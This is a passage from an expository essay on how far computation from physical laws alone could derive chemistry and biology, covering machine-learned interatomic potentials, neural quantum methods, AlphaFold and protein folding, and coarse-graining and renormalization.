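| Moving molecules more than 6 Å apart | 3.18 | 0.74 |
| Changing the total spin | 7.73 | 5.69 |

A MACE model trained on OMol25 had larger errors than both on the last three tests: 7.8, 5.7 and 10.1 kcal/mol.

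All these tests use familiar elements. OMol25 has no elements heavier than bismuth, so a potential trained only on OMol25 would have no meaningful starting numbers for uranium, while a quantum calculation needs only the charge and mass of the uranium nucleus.

High pressure causes a similar problem. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (2025), Loew, Schmidt and colleagues found that potentials became much less accurate as the pressure rose to 150 gigapascals (GPa), slightly more than at the top of the Earth's core. They blamed the training data, which contained few compressed structures. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports that five published potentials agreed to within 12 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom at 25 GPa, but had errors of 400 to 5,000 meV per atom at 150 GPa. Tuga-FF, a new potential whose training data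 included high pressures, had an error of 21 meV.

A potential with a small average error can also make a large error in a reaction rate. Creed and colleagues cite a test of the energy barriers that atoms cross when they move through a solid. The predicted barriers were off by 0.74 eV, even though the energy of the system was off by only 0.008 eV. At room temperature, an error of 0.74 eV changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than a trillion. Most training data show atoms close to their resting positions, so potentials tend to underestimate the energy of the strained arrangements between those positions. Adding distorted structures to the training data helps a lot.

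Long simulations can fail completely, for example if an inaccurate force pushes the atoms into an impossible arrangement. *UniFFBench* (2025) found that the potentials it tested differed in raw speed by a factor of four, but by a factor of 53 after accounting for how often their simulations ran to the end.

Some potentials do surprisingly well on new problems. MACE-MP-0 was trained on crystals near their resting positions, yet it can run stable simulations of liquids. Creed and colleagues still think that most successes so far are "sophisticated interpolation" rather than discoveries of new physics.

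### Who chose the molecules?

A reasoner that knew only the laws of physics could run DFT calculations and train a network on them, but it could not have put together the OMol25 dataset. Levine and colleagues took fragments of proteins, DNA and RNA from structures that experimenters had measured. They added drug-like molecules from chemical databases, groups that chemists have attached to metals, and liquids used in batteries. Someone who had never observed life would have had no reason to pick these from all the possible molecules.

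*Accurate Chemistry Collection* (Ehlert, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) used a method much closer to what such a reasoner could do. A program listed possible ways to connect atoms, limited only by the largest number of bonds each element could form, such as two for oxygen and four for carbon. It then calculated which structures were stable. A reasoner could work out the bond limits from quantum mechanics, or leave them out and discard more unstable structures.

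This produced about a million different structures with up to five atoms other than hydrogen, and the researchers calculated accurate energies for 73,040 of them. The number of possible molecules grows too fast with size for anyone to list every one as large as a protein. But a potential works with small neighbourhoods of atoms, and large molecules share many of these with small ones.

The simulation can also help choose the training data. When the atoms reach an arrangement unlike any in that data, the program can pause, run a quantum calculation on the arrangement and retrain the potential. A reasoner could build a potential this way without observing any molecules, although it would still have to decide what to simulate.

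### Learning the missing part of DFT

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a Microsoft neural network that estimates only the exchange–correlation energy, the part of a DFT calculation that chemists have to approximate. A DFT program that uses Skala still has to solve for the electrons in every new molecule, so it is much slower than a machine-learned potential.

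Skala avoids many of the errors of older versions of DFT because its training data come from more accurate methods, mainly coupled cluster. The current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, including those from an enlarged version of the collection that Ehlert and colleagues started. On GMTKN55 its weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than ωB97M-V's, and its computing time grows more slowly with the size of the molecule than ωB97M-V's does. For the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol across 183 small molecules. Adding 17 molecules with more strongly correlated electrons, which were missing from much of the training data, raises the average to 1.23 kcal/mol.

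The exact formula for the exchange–correlation energy is the same for every molecule, so what Skala learns from small molecules should apply to large ones, but it doesn't always. For different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, its average error is 8.2 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, a version of DFT from the 1990s.

Luise and colleagues built some known mathematical rules into Skala, but it learned at least one other from the data. Electrons move faster when they avoid each other, which raises their kinetic energy. A version of Skala trained only on the energies needed to break up molecules largely violated this rule. The version trained on all the data obeyed it for the atoms the team tested.

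A reasoner without a laboratory could have built a very similar model, because coupled cluster calculations need no experimental data. However, Luise and colleagues began the training with electron densities from B3LYP, which its developers had partly tuned to experiments, and borrowed an existing correction for the weak attraction between distant electrons. More computation could probably replace both.

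### Solving the equation without a dataset

FermiNet needs no training data at all. Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, gave it only the positions and charges of the nuclei. Their method relies on the variational principle, which says that no allowed wavefunction $\psi$ can have an average energy below the true ground-state energy $E_0$:

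$$E[\psi] = \frac{\int \psi^* H \psi}{\int |\psi|^2} \geq E_0$$

The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns a value for $\psi$. Its design ensures that swapping two electrons with the same spin changes the sign of $\psi$. The program samples many sets of positions, with probabilities proportional to $|\psi|^2$, and uses them to estimate the energy. It then adjusts the network to lower the energy and repeats. A lower energy is always a better estimate, so the program doesn't require the right answer in advance.

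FermiNet was more accurate than coupled cluster for a nitrogen molecule being pulled apart and for a chain of hydrogen atoms. In both, the electrons are strongly correlated.

A reasoner could also check its results without experiments. In *Scaling universal Fermi network toward ground states*, Li, Poldmaa and colleagues (2026) made a similar network larger, then tried to improve each wavefunction with a separate method, diffusion Monte Carlo. The improvement shrank towards zero as the network grew, which suggests that the network was approaching the ground state. This is good evidence but not proof, because their version of diffusion Monte Carlo keeps the phase of the wavefunction fixed and can't correct errors in the phase.

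These networks need a lot of computation. *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) says that they typically handle only tens of electrons, even though their computing time is often said to grow like $N^4$, much more slowly than for CCSD(T). Reusing what a network has learned from other molecules can save time. *Position* (2026), an overview of machine learning in quantum chemistry, discusses Orbformer, which can accurately describe bonds breaking. It trained on 22,000 structures that people had to choose, but it did not need to be given their energies.

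### The phase diagram of water

Water freezes into many kinds of ice, depending on the temperature and pressure. Reinhardt and Cheng (2020), in *Quantum-mechanical exploration of the phase diagram of water*, calculated which kind is stable under which conditions, at up to 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. The stable form is the one with the lowest chemical potential $\mu$, which here means the free energy per molecule. They calculated it in stages:

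$$\mu = \mu_{\text{reference}} + \Delta\mu_{\text{potential}} + \Delta\mu_{\text{DFT}} + \Delta\mu_{\text{nuclei}}$$

For each ice, they started with a simplified crystal whose free energy they knew, and gradually changed its forces into those of a machine-learned potential. They then corrected the difference between the potential and DFT. The standard way to do this is to take snapshots from a simulation of $N$ molecules at temperature $T$, recalculate their energies with DFT, and average:

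$$\Delta\mu_{\text{DFT}} = -\frac{kT}{N}\ln\left\langle e^{-(E_{\text{DFT}}-E_{\text{potential}})/kT}\right\rangle$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The last term accounts for the quantum motion of the nuclei. DFT alone would have been far too slow for the long simulations, but the correction needs it only for the snapshots.

They tested 50 ice structures, most of them from an earlier search of 15,859 hypothetical ones. Only 12 came close to being stable, and experimenters had already found all 12. The potential was trained only on liquid water, but it described the ices fairly well because molecules have similar surroundings in the liquid and in ice. On its own, it missed ices III and V. With the corrections, ice V appeared and most of the diagram closely matched experiments.

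Ice III was still missing from the calculated phase diagram. Its free energy was too high by only about 2 meV per molecule (0.05 kcal/mol). That is a twentieth of chemical accuracy and about the size of the uncertainty in the calculation. Deriving a phase diagram can therefore require much more precision than most chemistry does.

Three versions of DFT gave melting points for ice of 280, 274 and 268 K at normal pressure, where the real value is 273 K. B3LYP came closest but was less accurate for the rest of the phase diagram, so a reasoner that could not measure the melting point would have had no clear reason to prefer it. It could still have concluded that ice melts at roughly 270 or 280 K. Reinhardt and Cheng also calculated, correctly, that ice made from heavy water melts about 4 K higher than ordinary ice.

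This derivation used some experimental results as well as physics. Reinhardt and Cheng included all the experimentally known ices among their candidates and used measurements to choose how the hydrogen atoms were arranged in ices III and V.

### How much computation is left?

These methods seriously weaken the argument that chemistry is too hard to compute because a wavefunction contains exponentially many numbers. When atoms respond mainly to their neighbours, a reasoner can do the demanding calculations on small groups of atoms and reuse the results in much larger systems. Systems with strongly correlated electrons or long-range forces remain harder to model.

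But a potential only makes each step faster, and the simulation still has to take every step. If each step covers a femtosecond, UMA-S-1.2 would take about 1.3 million years to simulate 1,000 atoms for one second on one graphics processor. An *E. coli* bacterium has around $10^{11}$ atoms and takes at least about 20 minutes to divide. At the same speed per atom, a million processors working together perfectly would take about 160 billion years to simulate one division, more than ten times the age of the universe.

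## Was protein structure prediction solved from physics?

Simulating a whole bacterium atom by atom is far out of reach, but a typical protein has only a few thousand atoms. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to function. For half a century, biologists tried to predict that shape from the protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids. Physics-based simulations have now folded some small proteins. But AlphaFold, the program that solved the problem for most proteins, learned from experimentally measured structures and from the sequences of related proteins in other organisms.

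### The sequence determines the shape

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein can fold into its shape without help from the cell. His Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1972), describes experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme from cattle with 124 amino acids. Four bonds between sulfur atoms hold the folded chain together. They join eight of the amino acids in pairs, which can be done in $7 \times 5 \times 3 = 105$ ways.

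Anfinsen's team unfolded the enzyme with urea, broke its four bonds, and let new ones form while the chain was still unfolded. This produced a mixture of many or all of the 105 pairings, with about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity. The team then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the bonds swap partners. Eventually the whole mixture turned back into normal ribonuclease.

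Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings. If so, the sequence and the surroundings together determine the shape. Insulin is one exception. When Anfinsen's group let the bonds in insulin swap partners, the insulin became scrambled, because cells make it as a longer chain and cut out a piece after the bonds have formed. The sequence of finished insulin therefore leaves out part of the chain that originally folded.

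### Levinthal's paradox

A protein cannot find its shape by going through all the possibilities. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids has $10^{300}$ possible configurations. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give a more cautious version of the argument. If a chain has 100 links between amino acids and each link can be in three states, the number of shapes is

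$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$$

At $10^{13}$ shapes a second, it would take about $10^{27}$ years to go through them all. Many real proteins fold in seconds or less.

Levinthal did not think this was a mystery. He suggested that neighbouring amino acids quickly form small local structures, which guide the rest of the folding. He also thought the final shape might not be the one with the lowest free energy, only one stable enough to last. As evidence, he described a mutant bacterial enzyme that forms only below 37 °C but survives up to 90 °C once formed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the slow step was the joining of two chains, not the folding of either one.

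Zwanzig and colleagues used a simple model to show how little guidance a chain needs. Each of its $N$ links is either correct or incorrect. Correct links become incorrect at a rate $k_0$, and incorrect links become correct at a rate $k_1$. If a link can be incorrect in $\nu$ ways, each of which costs an extra energy $U$, then

$$K = \frac{k_0}{k_1} = \nu e^{-U/kT}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The average time before all the links are correct at once is roughly

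$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{N k_0}$$

If there is no energy penalty and each link can be incorrect in two ways, $1 + K$ is 3 and the result is again Levinthal's enormous number. The table uses their example of 100 links, with $k_1$ set to a billion per second.

| Energy cost of an incorrect link | Average time to reach the correct shape |
|---|---|
| 0 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ years |
| $1\,kT$ | 400,000 years |
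| $2\,kT$ | 1 second |
| $3\,kT$ | about a microsecond |

At room temperature, $2\,kT$ is only about 1.2 kcal/mol, close to what chemists call chemical accuracy.

The model is a simplification that assumes each link favors its correct state whatever the rest of the chain is doing. At $2\,kT$, about a fifth of the links are incorrect at any moment, so the chain would lose the correct shape almost as soon as it reached it. A real protein stays folded because parts that are far apart along the chain attract each other once they meet. Rose, in *Protein folding*, adds that the paradox disappears if we count the ways to arrange ready-made pieces such as helices, rather than individual links.

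### Why natural proteins fold reliably

Zwanzig and colleagues assumed that the energy favors the correct shape, but a random chain might have no such preference. In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues compare Levinthal's picture to a flat golf course with a single hole. A ball rolling at random would almost never fall in, but it would get there quickly if the ground sloped towards the hole from every side, like a funnel.

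Most sequences have neither landscape and are frustrated, like spin glasses. For example, pulling two water-avoiding amino acids together may force other parts of the chain into contact, even though those parts would have lower energy apart. A frustrated chain has many different low-energy shapes with high barriers between them, so it can get stuck in any of them. Bryngelson and colleagues report that in experiments on random and designed sequences, most chains had several folded shapes.

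Natural proteins belong to the small fraction of sequences that fold reliably. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* attributes this to natural selection, which favored sequences with few conflicts. Many sequences can fold into the same shape with few conflicts, which helps explain why proteins come in families.

A reasoner who had never seen a protein could predict that if organisms depend on folded chains, most of those chains will have funnel-shaped energy landscapes, and that a simulation can therefore fold them without trying every shape.

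### Folding proteins by simulation

Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, simulated every atom of 12 small proteins, each 10 to 80 amino acids long, and of the water around them. They used Anton, a supercomputer that their company, D. E. Shaw Research, had designed for such simulations. Each simulation covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. Together they covered about 8 milliseconds, which would be 8 trillion steps at one femtosecond per step.

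In the simulations, proteins folded or unfolded more than 400 times. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 Å of the measured one, averaged over the chain. One protein from the original list lost its folded shape, so the team replaced it with another from the same family. In most of the proteins, the parts took shape in roughly the same order every time.

These were some of the easiest proteins to simulate. According to *Life in Phases*, measured folding times range from microseconds for small proteins to hours for large ones. A protein that takes one second to fold would need a simulation a thousand times longer than Anton's longest and would probably have more atoms too.

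Nor did the simulations start from the basic equations of physics. To save time, they used a force field, a formula that gives the energy of the atoms directly from their positions. A typical force field has the form

$$E = \sum_{\text{bonds}} k_b(b-b_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{angles}} k_\theta(\theta-\theta_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{twists}} k_\phi\left[1+\cos(n\phi-\delta)\right] + \sum_{i<j}\left[\frac{A_{ij}}{r_{ij}^{12}}-\frac{B_{ij}}{r_{ij}^{6}}+\frac{q_iq_j}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r_{ij}}\right]$$

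The first three sums describe the stretching, bending and twisting of bonds. The last describes how atoms that are not directly bonded repel and attract each other. Developers choose the constants to match quantum calculations and experiments on small molecules.

Small changes to the constants can affect whether a simulated protein folds. In *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (2012), Lindorff-Larsen, Maragakis and colleagues tested eight force fields on two small proteins, one made of helices and one of flat sheets. CHARMM22 folded neither. CHARMM27 favored helices too strongly and folded only the helical protein. CHARMM22\* folded both, but its developers had adjusted it to match measurements of how often a 15-amino-acid chain forms a helix. Lindorff-Larsen explains in the abstract of a 2011 talk in Cambridge that the team chose the force field for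 the 12 proteins after comparing several with experimental data.

A reasoner without a laboratory could use machine-learned potentials instead, but they are much slower than force fields. Suppose a small protein and its water have 10,000 atoms. At the speed of Meta's UMA-S-1.2, one graphics processor would take about 13,000 years to simulate a millisecond of their motion.

### What evolution reveals about shape

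According to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear by around 2010 that physics alone would not predict protein structures to atomic accuracy without something as revolutionary as quantum computing. Researchers turned to evolutionary statistics, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves.

Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 57. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and might weaken the protein. A second mutation that makes position 57 positive would restore the attraction. If we compare the same protein in many species, we may find positive–negative in half of them, negative–positive in the other half, and almost never two equal charges. We can measure the connection with the mutual information

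$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of species with $a$ at the first position and $b$ at the second. In this example it is one bit. If the two positions varied independently, it would be zero.

Two positions in a protein may vary together without touching. For example, positions 12 and 90 may do so because both touch position 57. Researchers developed better statistics to separate these indirect connections from direct ones. Even imperfect information about contacts can help a simulation. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes how Ken Dill's group accurately predicted the structures of some small proteins by steering simulations with contacts deduced from the sequence.

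### AlphaFold 2

John Jumper worked on Anton before he led the AlphaFold team at DeepMind, and he is a co-author of *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010). AlphaFold 2 took a very different approach. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how it makes a prediction:

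1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that matching positions are in the same column.
2. A neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly updates it from the related sequences. It also uses triangles of amino acids, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent with one another.
3. A second network starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves and rotates each one until they form a structure.
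4. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

In 2020 the AlphaFold team entered CASP14, a blind test on structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the main chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors, reported in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold's models were often essentially indistinguishable from measured structures.

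AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Experimenters had by then spent decades determining structures, and a single one can take months or years. One of the databases AlphaFold searches has about 2.2 billion protein sequences, many of them from DNA in soil and seawater. Its developers also trained it on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

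AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 helps only a little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold needs these sequences to find a protein's rough shape but not to work out the details.

DeepMind gave AlphaFold some knowledge of geometry but almost none of the forces between atoms. Its predicted structures have correct hydrogen bonds, for example, although it has no built-in rule for them. AlphaFold does use a force field at the very end to correct impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, but this doesn't make the overall structure more accurate.

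### Did AlphaFold learn physics anyway?

A network could predict structures well either by learning which shapes have low energy or by recognising patterns from proteins it has seen. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold 2 does the first. They gave it a protein's sequence and a possible structure, but no related sequences. Using AlphaFold's confidence and how much it changed the structure, they ranked possible structures by quality as accurately as the best methods designed for that purpose. They concluded that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and uses related sequences mainly to find where the energy is low. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) describes this finding as important for predicting structures from a single sequence.

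Designed proteins support this conclusion, because they have no evolutionary relatives. Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues reported in 2023 that using AlphaFold 2 or a similar program to discard unpromising designs raised the share of designs that worked in the laboratory nearly tenfold. However, designers usually aim for very stable proteins with regular shapes, which are easier to predict than most natural ones.

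Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane were more sceptical in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022). Programs such as AlphaFold 2 produce a series of intermediate structures before the final one, and the researchers compared these with experiments on how real proteins fold. The intermediate structures contained some information about the folding route, but a simple rule based on features such as chain length predicted it better. The intermediate structures also did not help predict how fast a protein folds.

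The two results are compatible, because a model can identify a protein's lowest-energy structure without predicting the route by which the protein folds into it. AlphaFold 2's training didn't include folding routes, so its failure to predict them doesn't show that it learned nothing about energies.

A 2025 study by Matthew Masters and colleagues is harder to reconcile with AlphaFold having a general knowledge of physics. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how proteins bind to other molecules. In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, and replaced all the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of the attraction between the enzyme and ATP, but the programs still put ATP in the same pocket. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead,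 the programs still tended to put ATP there, sometimes overlapping other atoms.

A separate 2025 benchmark, Runs N' Poses, found that such programs did worse on complexes that were less like those in their training data, as we would expect if they relied partly on memory. But newer programs may do better. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, reported that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult benchmark of this kind.

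Most plausibly, these networks learn rules that work like physics for the kinds of molecule common in their training data. AlphaFold's rules may fail for a chain that would never have survived natural selection, whereas Anfinsen's principle applies to any chain in any surroundings.

### More recent systems

At CASP16 in 2024, predictors found the right overall fold for every protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit), according to the assessors' 2025 report. They had more trouble with parts that change shape when they bind to something else.

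Predictions of RNA structures were much worse. RNA obeys the same physics as protein, and its sequences also contain an evolutionary record, but experimenters have measured far fewer RNA structures. For natural RNAs with a previously unseen structure, no prediction at CASP16 scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Besides the shortage of data, RNA's flexibility probably made prediction harder. Still, a program that had learned general physics from proteins ought to have predicted RNA structures more accurately.

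Other systems combine data with simulation. BioEmu, described in *Science* in 2025, predicts the range of shapes a protein takes as it moves, instead of a single structure. Microsoft researchers trained it on AlphaFold's predictions, more than 200 milliseconds of simulations, and laboratory measurements of protein stability. It can estimate differences in free energy between shapes to within about 1 kcal/mol. It produces thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor, while simulations of the same motions can take months on a supercomputer. Part of its training data came from physics, so a reasoner who knew only the physical laws could produce similar data for that part.

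### Could someone have done it without the data?

People who doubted that protein structures could be predicted were wrong. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers". AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a 384-amino-acid protein in about a minute on one graphics processor, once it has the related sequences. Its success is a good reason to distrust arguments that a problem must be infeasible because it has an enormous number of possible answers.

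But AlphaFold's success does not show that anyone could have done the same from the laws of physics alone, because it relied on the results of experiments. It was trained on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, which were determined largely by physical experiments. The sequence databases it used are, in effect, a record of many more experiments, since each sequence comes from a line of organisms whose proteins worked well enough for them to survive.

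A reasoner with enough computing power might replace the measured structures with simulated ones. Jumper and colleagues count around 100,000 different proteins with measured structures. Simulating 100,000 small proteins for a millisecond each would produce 100 seconds of simulated time, 12,500 times as much as in the Anton study. At the speed of UMA-S-1.2, with 10,000 atoms in each simulation, a million graphics processors would need about 1,300 years. A faster force field, fitted to quantum calculations, could reduce that time enormously if it were accurate enough. The reasoner could then train a network on the results and try it on larger proteins.

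The reasoner would also need suitable sequences to simulate, because most random ones do not fold reliably, but it could design them. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman and colleagues designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold not seen in nature, and its measured structure was within 1.2 Å of the design. Their program relied partly on statistics from natural proteins, but the reasoner could try to get similar information from its own simulations.

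The reasoner would still not know which proteins organisms on Earth have. Even if it knew which 20 amino acids to use, there would be about $10^{130}$ possible sequences of 100 amino acids. It might be able to calculate the shape of human haemoglobin from physics, but only if it already had the sequence.

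## When can the microscopic details be left out?

Physicists can predict the pressure in a tyre without following individual air molecules. They do this by coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only some aggregate quantities. If living things can be described in a similar way, a reasoner could skip most of the computation that deriving them from physics would otherwise require.

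For a gas, the coarse description is the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, which links pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature. It works partly because there are so many molecules. If a region contains $N$ molecules on average, the actual number typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, or a fraction $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the average. That is about 6 parts in a trillion for a litre of air, but 20% for a cube 10 nanometres across, which holds about 25 molecules. The law also works because collisions scramble everything about the gas except a few totals they cannot change, such as its energy and the number of molecules.

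Tides can be predicted without the microscopic details of water. Gravity accelerates all materials equally, and a tide crosses an ocean of depth $h$ at a speed of about $\sqrt{gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For an ocean 4 km deep, this is about 200 metres a second. Neither the acceleration nor the speed depends on what the liquid is made of, so an ocean of petrol would have nearly the same tides.

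Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses the gas law to argue that Wolfram's message about computational irreducibility is misleading. He points out that the motion of air molecules is as complex as anything could be, yet the right description of it is simple. He concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to identify the variables that matter. He is right that an irreducible process can have predictable features. But the gas law doesn't predict where a particular molecule will be a second from now, and some features of living things may be more like the position of a single molecule.

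### How details stop mattering

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues measured how quickly details lose their importance. In one of their models, particles sit on a row of sites. At each step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right, so the model has seven adjustable numbers. For each combination of these numbers, they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in that combination would affect the observed positions.

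After one step, all seven numbers were equally easy to measure. After many steps, only three combinations had much effect: the rate at which the number of particles grows or shrinks, their average drift, and how fast they spread. The other combinations affect finer details of the distribution, such as how lopsided it is. If the number of particles is constant, the lopsidedness after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so after 10,000 steps it is a hundredth of its value after one step. Very different hopping rules therefore produce almost the same bell curve.

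Machta and colleagues point out that describing how something diffuses in water doesn't require knowing the bond angle of a water molecule, and that nobody could work out the angle from the rate of diffusion. The properties of the molecules matter only through their effect on that rate, but a reasoner who couldn't measure it in a laboratory would still have to calculate it from those properties.

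Many models in other sciences also depend mainly on a few combinations of their parameters. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry for multiparameter models*, use the example of two substances that decay at different rates:

$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$$

If both rates are 1, the total at $t = 1$ is 0.736. Raising both to 1.1 lowers the total by 10%, but raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 changes it by only 0.5%. The average rate is therefore much easier to measure than the difference between the rates.

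Researchers call such models sloppy. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), they first noticed sloppiness in models of biochemical networks. In several of the models that Machta and colleagues compared, measuring the least important parameter combination would take at least $10^{10}$ times as much data as measuring the most important one.

This suggests that a cell's behavior may not depend on the exact rate of every reaction, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to derive biology. But the biologists who built these models already knew which molecules react with which. A reasoner starting from physics would have to find that out before it could ignore the exact rates.

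### One step of renormalization

Renormalization is a systematic way to find out which details matter at large scales. It removes the smallest-scale variables, works out how the remaining ones interact, and repeats. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, applies it to a row of spins, each $+1$ or $-1$. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + s_3s_4 + \dots)}$$

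where the coupling $K$ is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature. A large $K$ means that neighbours usually agree.

To remove every second spin, a method called decimation, we add up the probabilities for both of its possible values. For the spin $s_2$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$, this gives

$$e^{K(s_1+s_3)} + e^{-K(s_1+s_3)} = \begin{cases} 2\cosh 2K & \text{if } s_1 = s_3 \\ 2 & \text{if } s_1 \neq s_3 \end{cases}$$

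We want to write this as $A\,e^{K's_1s_3}$, as if $s_1$ and $s_3$ were now neighbours with a new coupling $K'$. That requires $A\,e^{K'} = 2\cosh 2K$ and $A\,e^{-K'} = 2$. Dividing the first by the second gives $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, so

$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$$

The new chain has half as many spins and obeys the same kind of law, and no information about the remaining spins has been lost. Starting from $K = 1$ and repeating the step gives:

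| Original distance between the remaining spins | Coupling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.013 |

Spins 16 places apart hardly affect each other. The coupling shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value, so a long chain is disordered at any temperature above absolute zero.

On a two-dimensional grid, the coupling shrinks if it starts below about 0.44 and grows if it starts above. A grid whose coupling starts above this critical value is therefore magnetic, and a grid exactly at the critical value looks statistically the same at every scale. The calculation is also harder, because removing spins creates new interactions between more distant spins. Physicists usually have to approximate these interactions, and according to the MIT notes, they cannot control the errors in most of these approximations.

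### Relevant parameters and universality

Physicists call a parameter relevant if its effect grows as they repeat the step and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. Machta and colleagues tested this on a 64 × 64 grid of spins at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters. As they observed fewer and fewer of the spins, the difference between the temperature and its critical value remained easy to measure, as did the external magnetic field. The other parameter combinations became steadily harder to measure.

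Systems that differ only in irrelevant parameters behave alike near their critical points. Physicists call this universality. Just below its critical temperature $T_c$, a magnet's magnetization is proportional to $(T_c - T)^\beta$. For a three-dimensional grid of spins that each point up or down, $\beta$ is about 0.326. Some pairs of liquids separate into two layers below a critical temperature, and the difference in composition between the layers follows the same law. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists measurements of $\beta$, including 0.324 ± 0.005 for a mixture of perfluoroheptane and carbon tetrachloride, and 0.315 ± 0.015 for a magnetic compound of uranium and phosphorus. Some other mixtures agree less well, with values as low as 0.289.

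Universality may even extend to particles that move under their own power, as bacteria do. Feng and Omar simulated such particles in *Critical Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Three Dimensions is Consistent with Ising Universality* (2025). These particles can separate into dense and sparse regions without attracting each other. Near the critical point, the results closely matched those for magnets. Studies of the same process in two dimensions disagree with one another.

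But universality leaves out much of what matters to an organism. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent $\beta$, yet water's critical temperature is 374 °C and carbon dioxide's is 31 °C. A reasoner can find those temperatures only by calculating how each substance's molecules interact.

### Simpler rules for cellular automata

Does coarse-graining also work for processes that seem computationally irreducible? Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided each row into blocks of $N$ cells and looked for a function $P$ that replaces each block with a single cell, and for a new rule $B$ that predicts how the replaced cells change. If $A$ is the original rule, the condition is

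$$P(A^N(\text{row})) = B(P(\text{row}))$$

for every possible row. Running the original rule for $N$ steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step. The function must also lose some information, since otherwise it would only relabel the cells.

Rule 146 produces a complicated, apparently random pattern. A cell becomes black if it and its two neighbours are 001, 100 or 111 (1 is black), and white otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all its cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous row.

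We can check this by working backwards. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all black. The five cells above them form three overlapping triples, each of which must be 001, 100 or 111. These fit together only as 11111. So three black cells in a row can come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128.

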